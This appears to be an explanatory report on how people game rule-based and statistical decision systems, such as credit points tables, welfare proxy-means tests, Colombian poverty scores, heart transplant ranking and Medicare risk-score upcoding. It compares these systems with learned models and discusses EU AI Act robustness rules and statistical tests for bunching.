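# Gaming of Rule-Based and Statistical Decision Systems Compared with Learned Models

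## What is a non-AI decision system, and what does it mean to game one?

Automated decision systems use information about a person, a payment or a file to make a decision without a human judging each case. Many use no modern artificial intelligence. Welfare offices calculate benefits with formulas, health programmes pay insurers according to scores, firewalls block traffic that matches a written rule, and online platforms compare uploaded pictures with lists of known ones. People manipulate all of these systems, and organisations are now replacing some of them with models that learn from data. Determining whether this makes manipulation harder, easier or just different requires comparing both kinds of system.

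Decision systems differ in who or what chooses the inputs and sets the weights, meaning how much each input counts. In a rule-based system, people do both. In a statistical score, such as the risk score that US Medicare uses to adjust its payments to private insurers, people choose the inputs and a calculation, usually a regression, fits the weights to past cases. In a learned model, a training procedure works out from data how to combine the inputs, and often which of them matter at all. Learned models range from ensembles of decision trees to the language models behind chatbots. Here, "non-AI system" means a rule-based system or a statistical score. The label is convenient, but European law complicates it.

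### One loan, decided three ways

Ana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. She earns €2,400 a month, has held her job for 18 months, owes €3,000 on a credit card with a €4,000 limit, and has missed no payments in two years. The bank's credit manager has written a points table, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 60 points or more.

| Input | Points | Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
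| Monthly income | under €1,500: 0; €1,500 to €2,499: 15; €2,500 or more: 30 | 15 |
| Time in current job | under two years: 0; two years or more: 20 | 0 |
| Card balance as a share of the limit | over 50%: 0; 50% or less: 25 | 0 |
| Missed payments in two years | one or more: 0; none: 30 | 30 |

Ana has 45 points and the bank refuses her. It would approve her if she had another €100 of monthly income, six more months in her job, or €1,000 less on her card. Smaller changes would add no points. If she pays off only €900, her balance is still 52.5% of the limit and her total is still 45. Anyone with a copy of the table can see exactly what to change and by how much.

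Now suppose the bank keeps the four inputs but fits the weights to its old loans with a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Write I for monthly income in thousands of euros, J for years in the job, C for the card balance as a share of the limit and M for the number of missed payments. The fitted score might be

z = 1.8 + 0.4 I + 0.2 J − 2 C − M

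with an estimated probability of repayment of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Ana's z is 1.8 + 0.96 + 0.3 − 1.5 = 1.56, or about 83%. The bank lends at 85%, which takes a z of about 1.735, so she is 0.175 short. Paying €350 off the card closes the gap. So would about €440 more in monthly income, or ten and a half more months in the job. The steps have gone and every euro counts a little, but the prices have also moved: the €100 of income that was enough under the points table now gets her less than a quarter of the way, and the card has become the cheap route.

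In the last version, the bank trains several hundred decision trees on two years of customers' transactions and on data from its phone app. Nobody writes down a weight for the card balance, and its effect on Ana may depend on whether her salary arrives on the same day each month and whether she paid a betting site last week. She can change far more than before, including the dates of her transfers, the account she gambles from and the phone she applies on. But she has much less idea which change will help, or whether one that helped her neighbour will hurt her.

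### Proxies, Goodhart's law and the honest way to a yes

The bank wants to know whether Ana will repay, but it cannot observe that in advance. It therefore relies on proxies, which are measurable inputs that stand in for repayment. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

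In the loan example, past borrowers with a half-empty card tended to be careful with money, because hardly anybody kept a card half empty to please the bank. Once the bank rewards a half-empty card, some careless people arrange to have one too, and it predicts repayment less well. Regression doesn't prevent this, because its weights describe people who borrowed before they had a reason to aim at the score. The bank can refit the model, which will shrink the weight on the card, but then a half-empty card also adds less to careful people's scores. The popular wording is a little too strong, though, because how far a measure decays depends on how easily people can change it without changing what it is meant to measure.

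Suppose Ana pays €1,000 off the card from her wages and doesn't borrow it again. She owes less, pays less interest and is somewhat more likely to repay, which the bank should want to reward. Suppose instead that she pays off the €1,000 with a loan from her brother the day before the card company reports her balance, then draws the money out again the next week to repay him. Her data look better to the bank, but her finances haven't improved. Gaming means changing the information a system uses, to get a better decision, without changing the quality the system is meant to measure. Ana could also inflate the income on her application, for example by persuading her employer to spread her annual bonus over her monthly payslips so that they show €2,500. Much gaming involves no lie, but if she just writes €2,500 on the form, she is gaming by lying, and a prosecutor would probably call it fraud.

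### Moves and countermoves

The distinction between gaming and improvement here follows *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018), which gives the example of an insurer that estimates customers' health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. A customer is gaming the estimate if he buys carrots he doesn't eat and straps the tracker to his dog, but not if he starts exercising and eating better, because that changes his health as well as the estimate. Bambauer and Zarsky use "gaming" as a neutral term that covers protesters as well as cheats.

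Real cases are less clear than the carrot example. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when a would-be home buyer takes out credit cards and dutifully pays them off, because doing so doesn't make the buyer a more responsible debtor. A lender could reply that a year of punctual payments is evidence of what it wants to know. Bambauer and Zarsky accept a similar argument for job-seekers who tidy up their social media, which they don't consider gaming if the restraint reflects the good judgement an employer is looking for. So whether an act counts as gaming depends on whether it changed the underlying quality, and outsiders can seldom tell that from the application alone.

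They sort the moves into four types. Avoidance means staying out of the system's reach, as smugglers do when they take roads without checkpoints. Altered conduct means changing one's behaviour so that the system accurately records something more favourable. For example, a borrower whose lender tracks her location might leave her phone at home when she goes to a casino. Altered input means falsifying the record, such as the income on a tax return. Obfuscation means flooding the system with misleading data, usually with other people's help. In 2016, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest in North Dakota, after rumours that police were using check-ins to identify protesters.

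Designers can respond to gaming by adding inputs or randomness, changing the model often, revealing less about it, collecting the same facts from several sources, or relying on things people cannot easily change. Bambauer and Zarsky illustrate this with US police guidelines for spotting drug couriers on highways, a rule-based system applied by people. Officers were to look for a single key on the ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. A courier who learns the list cleans the car and adds some keys. The police can then move to bridges that couriers have to cross and bring dogs, because large loads of some drugs smell whatever the driver does. They mostly cannot keep their criteria secret, since US law requires officers to explain their grounds for suspicion.

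These responses also harm honest people. Postcode and schooling are hard to fake partly because they are hard to change, so a poor applicant has little chance of improving a score that relies on them. Gaming also favours richer and better-educated people, who generally have more of the information, time and money it requires.

Bambauer and Zarsky also point out that complexity, frequent change, opacity and heavy data collection come with machine learning anyway, which is a reason to expect learned models to be harder to game. Their article sets out to classify tactics, and this argument is based on how the models are built. One weakness in it is that each new source of data gives people something else to tamper with.

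### What an attacker knows, touches and spends

Security researchers would call Ana an attacker, whatever her motives, and would first consider how much she knows about the system. If she has the points table, she can mount a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the design. If she sees only approvals and refusals, she is limited to a black-box attack, in which she applies, changes something, applies again, and compares results with friends. Most real applicants are somewhere in between, with a rough idea of what banks look for.

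The applicant can change some inputs more easily than others. She fills in some herself, while others reach the bank through her employer or a credit bureau, so she can influence those only indirectly. She can't change her past missed payments without tampering with the records. If the bank fitted its weights to old loan records, she could also try to influence those records, though a single applicant has little effect on them.

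The manipulation cost is the money, effort or risk it takes to shift an input by a given amount. It depends on how the applicant shifts the input. To report an extra €100 a month, Ana could work some evening shifts, or she could invent the income and risk prosecution. Theorists base formal models of gaming on this cost. In these models, an applicant manipulates an input when the better decision is worth more than the manipulation cost.

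A system's attack surface is all the places where an adversary can influence its decisions. How useful each place is to her depends on her knowledge, her access, and the money or effort required, so counting them is not enough. Ana's points table has four inputs, one of which she can't change because it depends on her past. The regression has the same four plus the loan records, which a ring of borrowers could distort by taking out small loans and repaying them. The tree ensemble has hundreds of inputs as well as the records, and Ana knows very little about how any of them affects the decision. She has more ways to influence the ensemble but less knowledge of which would work, and no definition can settle which of those differences matters more.

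### Where European law draws the line

In the European Union, whether software counts as AI determines who has a legal duty to make it resist manipulation. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The July 2026 amendments did not change the Act's definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

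Under that wording, Ana's points table is not an AI system and the tree ensemble is. The regression is harder to classify, and the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) support both answers. They treat supervised learning, in which a system learns from past cases labelled with the right answer, as an AI technique, and give fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example. A regression fitted to loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" fits that description. But the guidelines also exclude systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because these do not go beyond basic data processing. That sentence could exclude regression itself, or only the tools that improve it or speed it up. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?*, a law firm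 summary, interprets it as excluding linear regression itself. The guidelines also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can achieve, but the examples, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, are very different from credit scoring.

Systems built on hand-written rules may also count as AI. The guidelines class expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge specialists have written down, as AI and cite early programs for medical diagnosis, but sixteen paragraphs later they refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list as high-risk a tool that assigns people to apprenticeships by "predefined eligibility criteria", such as minimum qualifications. The draft treats the tool as an AI system, though that is in doubt if people wrote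 all the rules. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), working out which existing systems count as AI remains a challenge in finance, and it comes before any question about risk.

The answer matters for gaming because Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use, and the law firm William Fry notes that the draft guidelines expressly include the scoring models behind consumer loans and mortgages. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against AI-specific attacks, including data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from) and adversarial examples (inputs altered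 so that a model gets them wrong).

The Act does not define an AI-specific vulnerability. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) propose testing whether a weakness disappears when the AI model is replaced with a non-AI one, such as a set of human-written rules. Ana's trick with her brother's €1,000 also works on the points table, so the weakness is not AI-specific and only the general duty could cover it. Even that duty may not apply, because the bank invited Ana to apply, so she is not obviously an "unauthorised third party", and what she exploits is the bank's choice of proxy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets Article 15 as broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation, and also points to the Act's separate requirement to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which seems to fit Ana's trick better. If the bank goes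 back to the points table, neither duty applies, even though anyone with a copy of the table can game it.

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind the bank. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, postponed the high-risk rules, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The rules will now apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards,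 though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that rebuilds an old model to keep up with gamers may therefore bring it under Article 15.

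## How do people game published rules and cut-offs?

If Ana had the bank's points table, she could lie about her income, ask a friend at the bank to alter her file, move money around so that true records mislead, or stay six more months in a job she wants to leave, just for the points. People game real rules in all of these ways. Evidence of gaming is weaker for the more honest methods, because a lie leaves a discrepancy that somebody can check, while a real action taken for the sake of the score may leave nothing to find.

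### Under-reported televisions in Indonesia

Most households in developing countries pay no income tax, so governments cannot use tax records to identify the poor. Many governments instead send interviewers door to door to ask about housing and possessions, then predict each household's income from the answers. This method, called a proxy-means test, gives people a reason to look poorer than they are. In Indonesia, one often hears of families covering the television with a tarpaulin when the interviewers arrive.

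*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment inside Indonesia's 2015 census of the poor, which covered 25 million households. In randomly chosen provinces the form asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the others it asked how many rooms the house had. The form also asked about either mobile phone SIM cards or a modern toilet, again chosen at random. The government held meetings in every village to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits. It kept the formula secret, as almost all governments do, so people knew the questions but not the weights.

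About six months later, a separate national survey of some 290,000 households asked about all four items. In the provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households that reported having a flat screen was 1.7 percentage points lower. Only about 11% of households reported one, so this was a drop of roughly 15%. Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covers 85% to 90% of the market, and sales had not fallen. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to explain the drop in reported ownership, and the figures rule out a fall of more than about 4%, so people were still buying televisions but not reporting them.

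Nothing similar happened with rooms, toilets or SIM cards. An interviewer who walks through a house can see the rooms and the toilet. A SIM card is as easy to hide as a television, but nearly everyone has one, so owning one says little about whether a family is rich. When Banerjee and colleagues re-estimated the government's formula with the new items included, denying a television raised the chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points for many owners, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Households could not have known those numbers, but they seem to have guessed that denying a television would help them most.

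The result is less solid than the size of the survey suggests. The experiment randomised only 34 provinces, and after correcting for the testing of four items, the television effect is statistically significant only if the analysis also adjusts for earlier differences between districts. The survey also did not affect benefits, so the drop reflects a habit of concealment that carried over from the census, where concealment may have been greater. A year later the gap had disappeared without any countermeasure. The government never used the new questions to choose beneficiaries, although households could not have known this.

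A simpler rule can provoke a more drastic response. In the 18th and 19th centuries, England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, which inspectors could count from the street. Owners couldn't hide the windows, so they boarded windows up and lost daylight. Indonesia's test used 34 housing characteristics and possessions, and households had little reason to give up any one of them when they could lie about it and keep it.

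### Colombian officials and the score of 47

An intermediary who fills in records, such as an insurer reporting diagnoses to Medicare or a town official entering survey answers, can change thousands of them, whereas a family that lies to an interviewer changes only one. In 1994 Colombia began a Census of the Poor, which gave every family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance and, later, for help with housing, food and education. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, and municipalities did the interviews and entered the answers.

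Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the records up to 1997, they found no reliable jump in the number of people at the cut-off score of 47. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and gave it to them in a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

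Camacho and Conover partly reconstructed how this happened. When they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they usually got the recorded score, so in most places the false information was in the answers and not just in the total. Some officials seem to have found a set of answers that worked and used it repeatedly. In one day, one municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all of whom scored 31. They had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same person had entered their data. Nationally, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them fell below the cut-off, compared with only half of the respondents in a 1993 household survey with no benefits at stake.

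Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of around 40 million. That is a third of the number who should have qualified according to survey data, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The amount of harm is also uncertain, because some of the three million may have been poor people whom the formula had misjudged.

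The motive appears to have been winning votes. The jump at 47 was larger in towns where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only among interviews from the six months before a new election. The jump was very slightly smaller in towns with more community organisations or newspaper readers, although other differences between the towns could explain this.

Before officials had the formula, many held a rush of census interviews ahead of elections, when voters still believed that an interview was enough to qualify. This was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt. Voters later learned that they needed a low score, at roughly the same time as officials learned how to produce one. The timing therefore fits the idea that the pamphlet caused the cheating, but demand for low scores was also rising.

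In 2003 the government started a second census with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in certain municipalities. Officials no longer knew the formula, but manipulation continued. Camacho and Conover mention a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census. They give no figures showing whether manipulation fell overall.

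### How to test for bunching

Economists call a pile-up of cases on the favourable side of a cut-off "bunching". Suppose a benefit goes to families with a score of 47 or less. An auditor uses the scores further from the cut-off to estimate that about 100 families should fall in the band just inside it and another 100 in the band just outside. She then counts the families in each band to check for bunching.

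| Band | Expected | Counted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just inside the cut-off | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| Just outside the cut-off | 100 | 40 | −60 |

A count like this typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a difference of 60 is very unlikely to be an accident. The surplus inside the cut-off also matches the shortage outside it, which suggests that about 60 families crossed it. They would make up 60% of the 100 families who belonged outside and 37.5% of the 160 now inside, though the auditor cannot tell which families they are. If she had counted 160 inside and 100 outside, the extra families would have come from further up the scale, or they might be people who applied only because they expected to qualify.

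The calculation is only as accurate as the expected 100. The auditor can estimate that number by drawing a smooth curve through the more distant bands, by looking at cases from before the rule existed, or by using a survey in which nobody gains from a low score. Camacho and Conover took the last approach, using household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, and found no jump at 47 in any of them.

Even a genuine jump may have causes other than gaming. Some formulas produce certain totals more often than others. People round their incomes, which creates a pile-up if the cut-off is a round number. Families just outside the line may appeal and get real errors corrected, while hardly anyone just inside it reports an error in their favour. Some people also really change their circumstances. If Ana permanently pays €1,000 off her card, she lands exactly on the bank's 50% limit, next to people who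 borrowed the money for a week. A parent who turns down overtime to stay under an income limit reports a true income, but the test counts that parent together with people who lied.

Camacho and Conover ruled out several of these explanations. The Colombian questionnaire allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the scores they produce show no break at 47. The 2003 household survey showed no jump either, although a recession had hit Colombia in 1999. The number of interviews in poorer and richer areas stayed fairly steady, which suggests that municipalities had not become better at finding poor neighbourhoods. A recession or a better search would also lower scores generally, not cut the distribution off at exactly 47. The copied answers are still the strongest evidence of fraud, because no change in the economy could produce them.

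Bunching also misses some of the worst cheating. The 45,000 people who scored 31 were 16 points below the cut-off, so they did not add to the bunching at 47. When people game a score by typing in different answers, going far past the cut-off is as easy as stopping at it, and a cheat who knows about the test has good reason to go further. Someone who has to pay for every point, as Ana does with her card, will normally stop as soon as she qualifies. The test is therefore better at detecting gaming that people have to pay for than gaming that is free.

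### Split deposits and borrowed credit histories

People can game some rules without entering false information. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, under a rule meant to expose money laundering and tax evasion. Banks have to add up what a customer deposits on the same day, so a drug dealer with $18,000 can deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. Both deposit slips are accurate, and neither deposit triggers the report.

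Congress responded in 1986 by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. Banks must also report patterns that look like structuring, even when each deposit is well below $10,000. A dealer can still use smaller and less regular amounts, several banks, or other people's accounts, but these methods take more time and involve more risk. Nobody knows how much money gets through, because successful structuring generates no report.

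The law against structuring depends on the depositor's purpose, which can't be determined from a list of deposits. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 every few days produces the same pattern as the dealer, and so does a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises. The US Internal Revenue Service nevertheless seized money from small businesses largely because of their deposit patterns. In 2014 it said it would generally stop such seizures when the money came from a lawful source. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that investigators had enforced the law mainly against people with lawful money, and in 2019 Congress passed a law limiting such seizures.

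A person's credit file can contain accurate history that belongs to somebody else. An American cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorised user, and the account's history may then appear on that person's credit file. Parents do this for their children. Companies also sell places on strangers' old, well-kept accounts, a practice called piggybacking. In 2007 Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, announced that its next version would ignore authorised users. It reversed the decision in 2008 after objections that the change would hurt people who legitimately shared an account, especially spouses. It said it would instead try to discount only the suspicious cases.

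The size of this market is hard to establish. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that a quick search found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". That is evidence of interest in gaming credit scores, but it doesn't show how many applicants have borrowed a credit history or whether those applicants repay less often.

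### Heart pumps and transplant priority

The most troubling forms of gaming involve actions with real consequences, such as changing a patient's treatment. In October 2018 the United States began ranking adults who need a donor heart in six statuses, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient's status depends partly on treatment, since doctors generally use stronger treatments on sicker people. High doses or combinations of inotropes, drugs that help the heart muscle pump, can qualify a patient for status 3. A balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the aorta to assist the heart, can qualify the same patient for status 2. A doctor can therefore move a patient up the list by choosing the pump over the drugs. If other doctors do this, a patient whose doctor doesn't may wait longer.

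In 2016, commenters warned the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, that the new ranking would encourage hospitals to use balloon pumps, which are easier to insert than some devices that earn a lower status. Carmack (2023) recounts these warnings in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing to OPTN's board. OPTN tightened the criteria but kept the pumps in status 2 because patients who had them were then dying on the waiting list about as often as others in that status.

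The share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of their transplant rose from 13% before the change to nearly 40% afterwards. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Colvin, Smith and colleagues, uses a narrower measure, the share of transplants in patients supported only by a balloon pump or only by ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. That share rose from 8.8% in 2017 to 33.1% in 2019.

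Those shares would have risen even if doctors had not changed any treatments, because the new ranking gave hearts to patients with pumps sooner. Data on who joined the list are stronger evidence that doctors changed treatments in the direction the ranking rewarded. In *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy*, Chung, Anderson and colleagues compared listings after the change with the number they would have expected. They estimated that there were 14% more listings in status 2 and 18% fewer with low-dose inotropes.

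Their reasons are harder to establish. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, a study of urgent patients who were not on ECMO, points out that the policy was meant to favour sicker people, and that newer technology may have kept some patients well enough for a transplant when they would previously have deteriorated. It also found that fewer of these patients died or deteriorated while waiting after 2018, with similar survival three years after transplant, so any gaming did not eliminate the benefits for this group.

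According to Carmack, patients with pumps died on the waiting list less often than others in status 2, at a rate closer to that of status 3, as expected if hospitals were putting pumps into less urgent patients. In May 2023 a subcommittee of the network concluded that many hospitals seemed to be using the pumps to get patients into status 2 (OPTN, 2023). The low death rate could also mean that the pumps work. *Time to rethink the prioritization of IABP patients in heart allocation systems* (2025) casts some doubt on that, because large trials found no survival benefit from balloon pumps in shock caused by a heart attack. But most people who receive a new heart have a disease of the heart muscle itself, so those trials don't show whether the pumps help them.

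OPTN considered moving patients with balloon pumps down to status 3 but decided against it, because a pump is the best treatment for some patients. Under the rule it adopted in December 2023, hospitals must show that inotropes failed to stabilise a patient before they inserted the pump, with exceptions for emergencies. To keep the patient in status 2, they must show every 14 days that they tried and failed to wean the patient off the pump. Of 2,206 balloon pump listings from the first three years of the ranking, between 65% and 83% would not have met the first requirement, depending on which records OPTN used. Nobody had told those hospitals to try inotropes first, so the range does not measure how many listings were gamed.

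The rule also covers other pumps that doctors thread through a blood vessel, because OPTN expected hospitals to switch to them otherwise. It leaves out devices that require major surgery, because OPTN thought hospitals would not put a patient through that just for a better place on the list.

By the time the rule took effect on 17 September 2025, after a delay in federal approval, many hospitals had already switched from balloon pumps to the Impella, a small pump that sits inside the heart. Colvin and colleagues report that the number of transplant recipients with balloon pumps fell from 952 in 2021 to 791 in 2024, while the number with an Impella rose from 4 to 1,103, although some of that increase came from changes in how the database classified devices. Both pumps could put a patient in status 2, so switching did not by itself raise a patient's priority, and hospitals may have preferred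 the Impella for medical reasons. Because of the switch, though, a rule aimed only at balloon pumps would have missed much of the problem.

Hospitals can also get around the criteria by asking a regional board for an exception, arguing that a patient is as urgent as others in a higher status. The 2018 ranking was supposed to make exceptions rarer, but *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports them in 30% to 40% of listings, with more than 95% of requests approved. It also cites evidence that patients with exceptions die less often on the list than those who meet the standard criteria, which would mean that some rank too high. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier findings on the top two statuses as mixed.

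Boards review these requests after the hospital has listed the patient, so a patient can receive a heart before the board turns the request down. OPTN (2025) expected the stricter pump rule to bring more exception requests at first and fewer problems with them later. Its heart committee decided to work on reforming the exception process, which could include reviewing requests before the higher status takes effect. The national figures for 2024 predate the new rule, so they cannot show whether hospitals now use fewer pumps or just write more requests.

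## How much does gaming a statistical score cost? The case of Medicare risk scores

The estimate of what gaming cost Colombia was rough. A better estimate is possible for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. This is because Medicare pays for similar patients in two ways, and only one of them rewards a longer list of diagnoses. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals mostly for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a monthly amount per member to cover their care. In 2025, private plans had about 35 million members, 55% of those eligible.

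### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

If Medicare paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would make money by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. To reduce this incentive, Medicare multiplies a base payment by each member's risk score. The score adds up weights for age, sex and groups of related diagnoses, and the average person in traditional Medicare scores 1.0. Experts choose the groups, and a regression fits the weights to what traditional Medicare patients with those diagnoses cost in the following year. Private insurers collect their members' diagnoses from doctors and report them to the government. Reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to raise the score is called upcoding.

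Reporting one more diagnosis can raise an insurer's Medicare payment by thousands of dollars. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. An insurer would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 if it had also reported vascular disease.

Congress knows that private plans report more diagnoses. Since 2010 Medicare has cut nearly all of their scores by a fixed percentage, which has been 5.9% since 2018. The law allows a bigger cut, but Medicare has always applied the minimum. To see how the cut works, suppose the base payment is $1,000 a month and two insurers each cover a woman whose health justifies a score of 0.9. The first reports her diagnoses as they are. The second adds a diagnosis that raises her score to 1.1.

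| | Score | Monthly payment | Score after the cut | Payment after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First insurer | 0.9 | $900 | 0.847 | $847 |
| Second insurer | 1.1 | $1,100 | 1.035 | $1,035 |

The extra diagnosis earns the second insurer $200 a month before the cut and $188 after it, so the cut barely reduces the incentive to add it. The first insurer, which inflated nothing, loses $53 a month, while the second still receives $135 more than the $900 that the woman's health justifies. An insurer with accurate scores would have to inflate them by about 6.3% to offset the cut.

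Higher scores also help an insurer win customers. A plan that offers to provide standard Medicare benefits for less than a local benchmark receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it spends mostly on extras such as dental care and lower charges. Medicare multiplies the benchmark by the plan's average risk score. MedPAC compares hypothetical plans with the same members and the same $900 monthly costs. Raising the score from 0.97 to 1.03 increases a plan's rebate from $15 to $52 per member per month. A plan that keeps the 0.97 score but earns the top quality rating gets $49, slightly less than the plan that raised its score through coding.

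### Separating inflated scores from sicker members

A private plan's members may have high scores because they are sicker than other people, or because the plan gives them higher scores than traditional Medicare would. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) separates the two explanations by looking at each county's average score across both kinds of coverage. If people kept the same scores when they moved from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average would stay the same, whether the healthy or the sick moved. If the average rises as more people join private plans, the plans must be giving the same people higher scores.

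After a change in the law, private plans grew quickly from 2006, and much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton found that when the plans' share of a county's Medicare population rose by 10 percentage points, the county's average risk score rose by 0.0064. In a county with 10,000 people on Medicare and an average score of 1.0, that means 1,000 people switched to private plans and the total of all scores rose by 64. That is 0.064 for each person who switched, or 6.4%. Real illness is unlikely to explain such a sudden change. A 6.4% rise in a whole county's average score would be equivalent to 39% of its Medicare population developing diabetes.

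They also followed people in Massachusetts who turned 65 and moved from commercial insurance into Medicare. The difference in recorded illness between those who later chose private plans and those who chose traditional Medicare was steady before 65 and jumped afterward. This second method used different people and comparisons, and gave an effect of similar size.

The inflation appeared to grow to 8.7% by a member's second year. In plans owned by doctors or hospitals it was 16%, nearly three times as high as in other plans. An insurer that wants more diagnoses normally has to persuade or pay doctors to record them, and shared ownership seems to make that easier. Geruso and Layton calculated that the excess would cost about $10.2 billion a year, or $650 per member, if the scores were not cut.

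MedPAC uses a simpler method on more recent data. It compares average scores in private plans and traditional Medicare, adjusting for age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes) and residence in an institution. In 2024 continuing members of private plans had an average score of 1.186, compared with 1.028 for comparable people in traditional Medicare. However, those characteristics predicted almost identical costs for the two groups. After including new members, whose scores don't yet depend on diagnoses, and people with kidney failure, MedPAC estimated the overall difference at 14%.

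MedPAC projects a difference of about 10% for 2026. The 5.9% cut reduces that to about 4%, or $22 billion of the projected $615 billion in payments. The projection could be well off. In 2025 MedPAC expected that year's difference to be 16%, but it has since revised the figure to 12%, mainly because scores were lower in newer data.

An even larger overpayment arises because people who join private plans tend to cost less than their scores predict, even if nobody has inflated those scores. MedPAC estimates that this adds $57 billion in 2026. Insurers can encourage it through the benefits they offer, but it also happens because some people go to the doctor less than others with the same diagnoses.

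### Which insurers gain

Insurers varied widely around the 4% average. In 2024 about half of the organisations in MedPAC's comparison, with 16% of the members, reported so few extra diagnoses that the cut left them worse off. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare. Among the ten largest insurers, scores ranged from about 8% below that level to about 20% above it.

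A bigger flat cut would therefore recover more money but do more harm to insurers that don't inflate their scores. MedPAC calculates that Medicare would need to cut scores by 9.3% in 2026 to cancel the average difference. MedPAC prefers to remove the sources of the extra diagnoses first, then correct the remaining difference, perhaps with separate cuts for plans with high, medium and low coding.

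That requires knowing which plans game most, and a high score alone doesn't prove gaming. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang and colleagues (2024) treat this as a causal problem and ask how the diagnoses of the same patients would change if a different organisation recorded them. They prove that, under their assumptions, the data are enough to rank organisations by their tendency to game, but not to measure how strong that tendency is. A ranking would help Medicare choose whom to audit first, but not work out how much to deduct.

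### How much of the $22 billion is gaming?

MedPAC counts the extra diagnoses that private plans record for any reason, including fraud and more complete records. Insurers argue that they find real illnesses that traditional Medicare misses, and MedPAC accepts that this happens. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little financial reason to list every condition.

More complete records can still lead to overpayment, even when every reported diagnosis is true. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients of the same age, 20 have an illness that raises their yearly cost from $10,000 to $15,000. In traditional Medicare, doctors record the illness in only ten of the 20. A regression on those records produces a starting amount of $10,556 per patient and adds $4,444 for the diagnosis. The starting amount is too high because it includes some of the cost of the ten unrecorded cases. An insurer with identical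 patients that records all 20 cases then receives $1,144,444, which is 4% more than the $1,100,000 those patients would cost traditional Medicare.

Whether this is gaming is debatable. The record has become more accurate, but the patients are no sicker, and the insurer may have searched for the diagnoses only because they bring in money. The distinction doesn't affect the government's budget, but it matters for enforcement. The government can demand repayment for a diagnosis that the medical record doesn't support, but not for a supported one that a traditional Medicare doctor would have left out.

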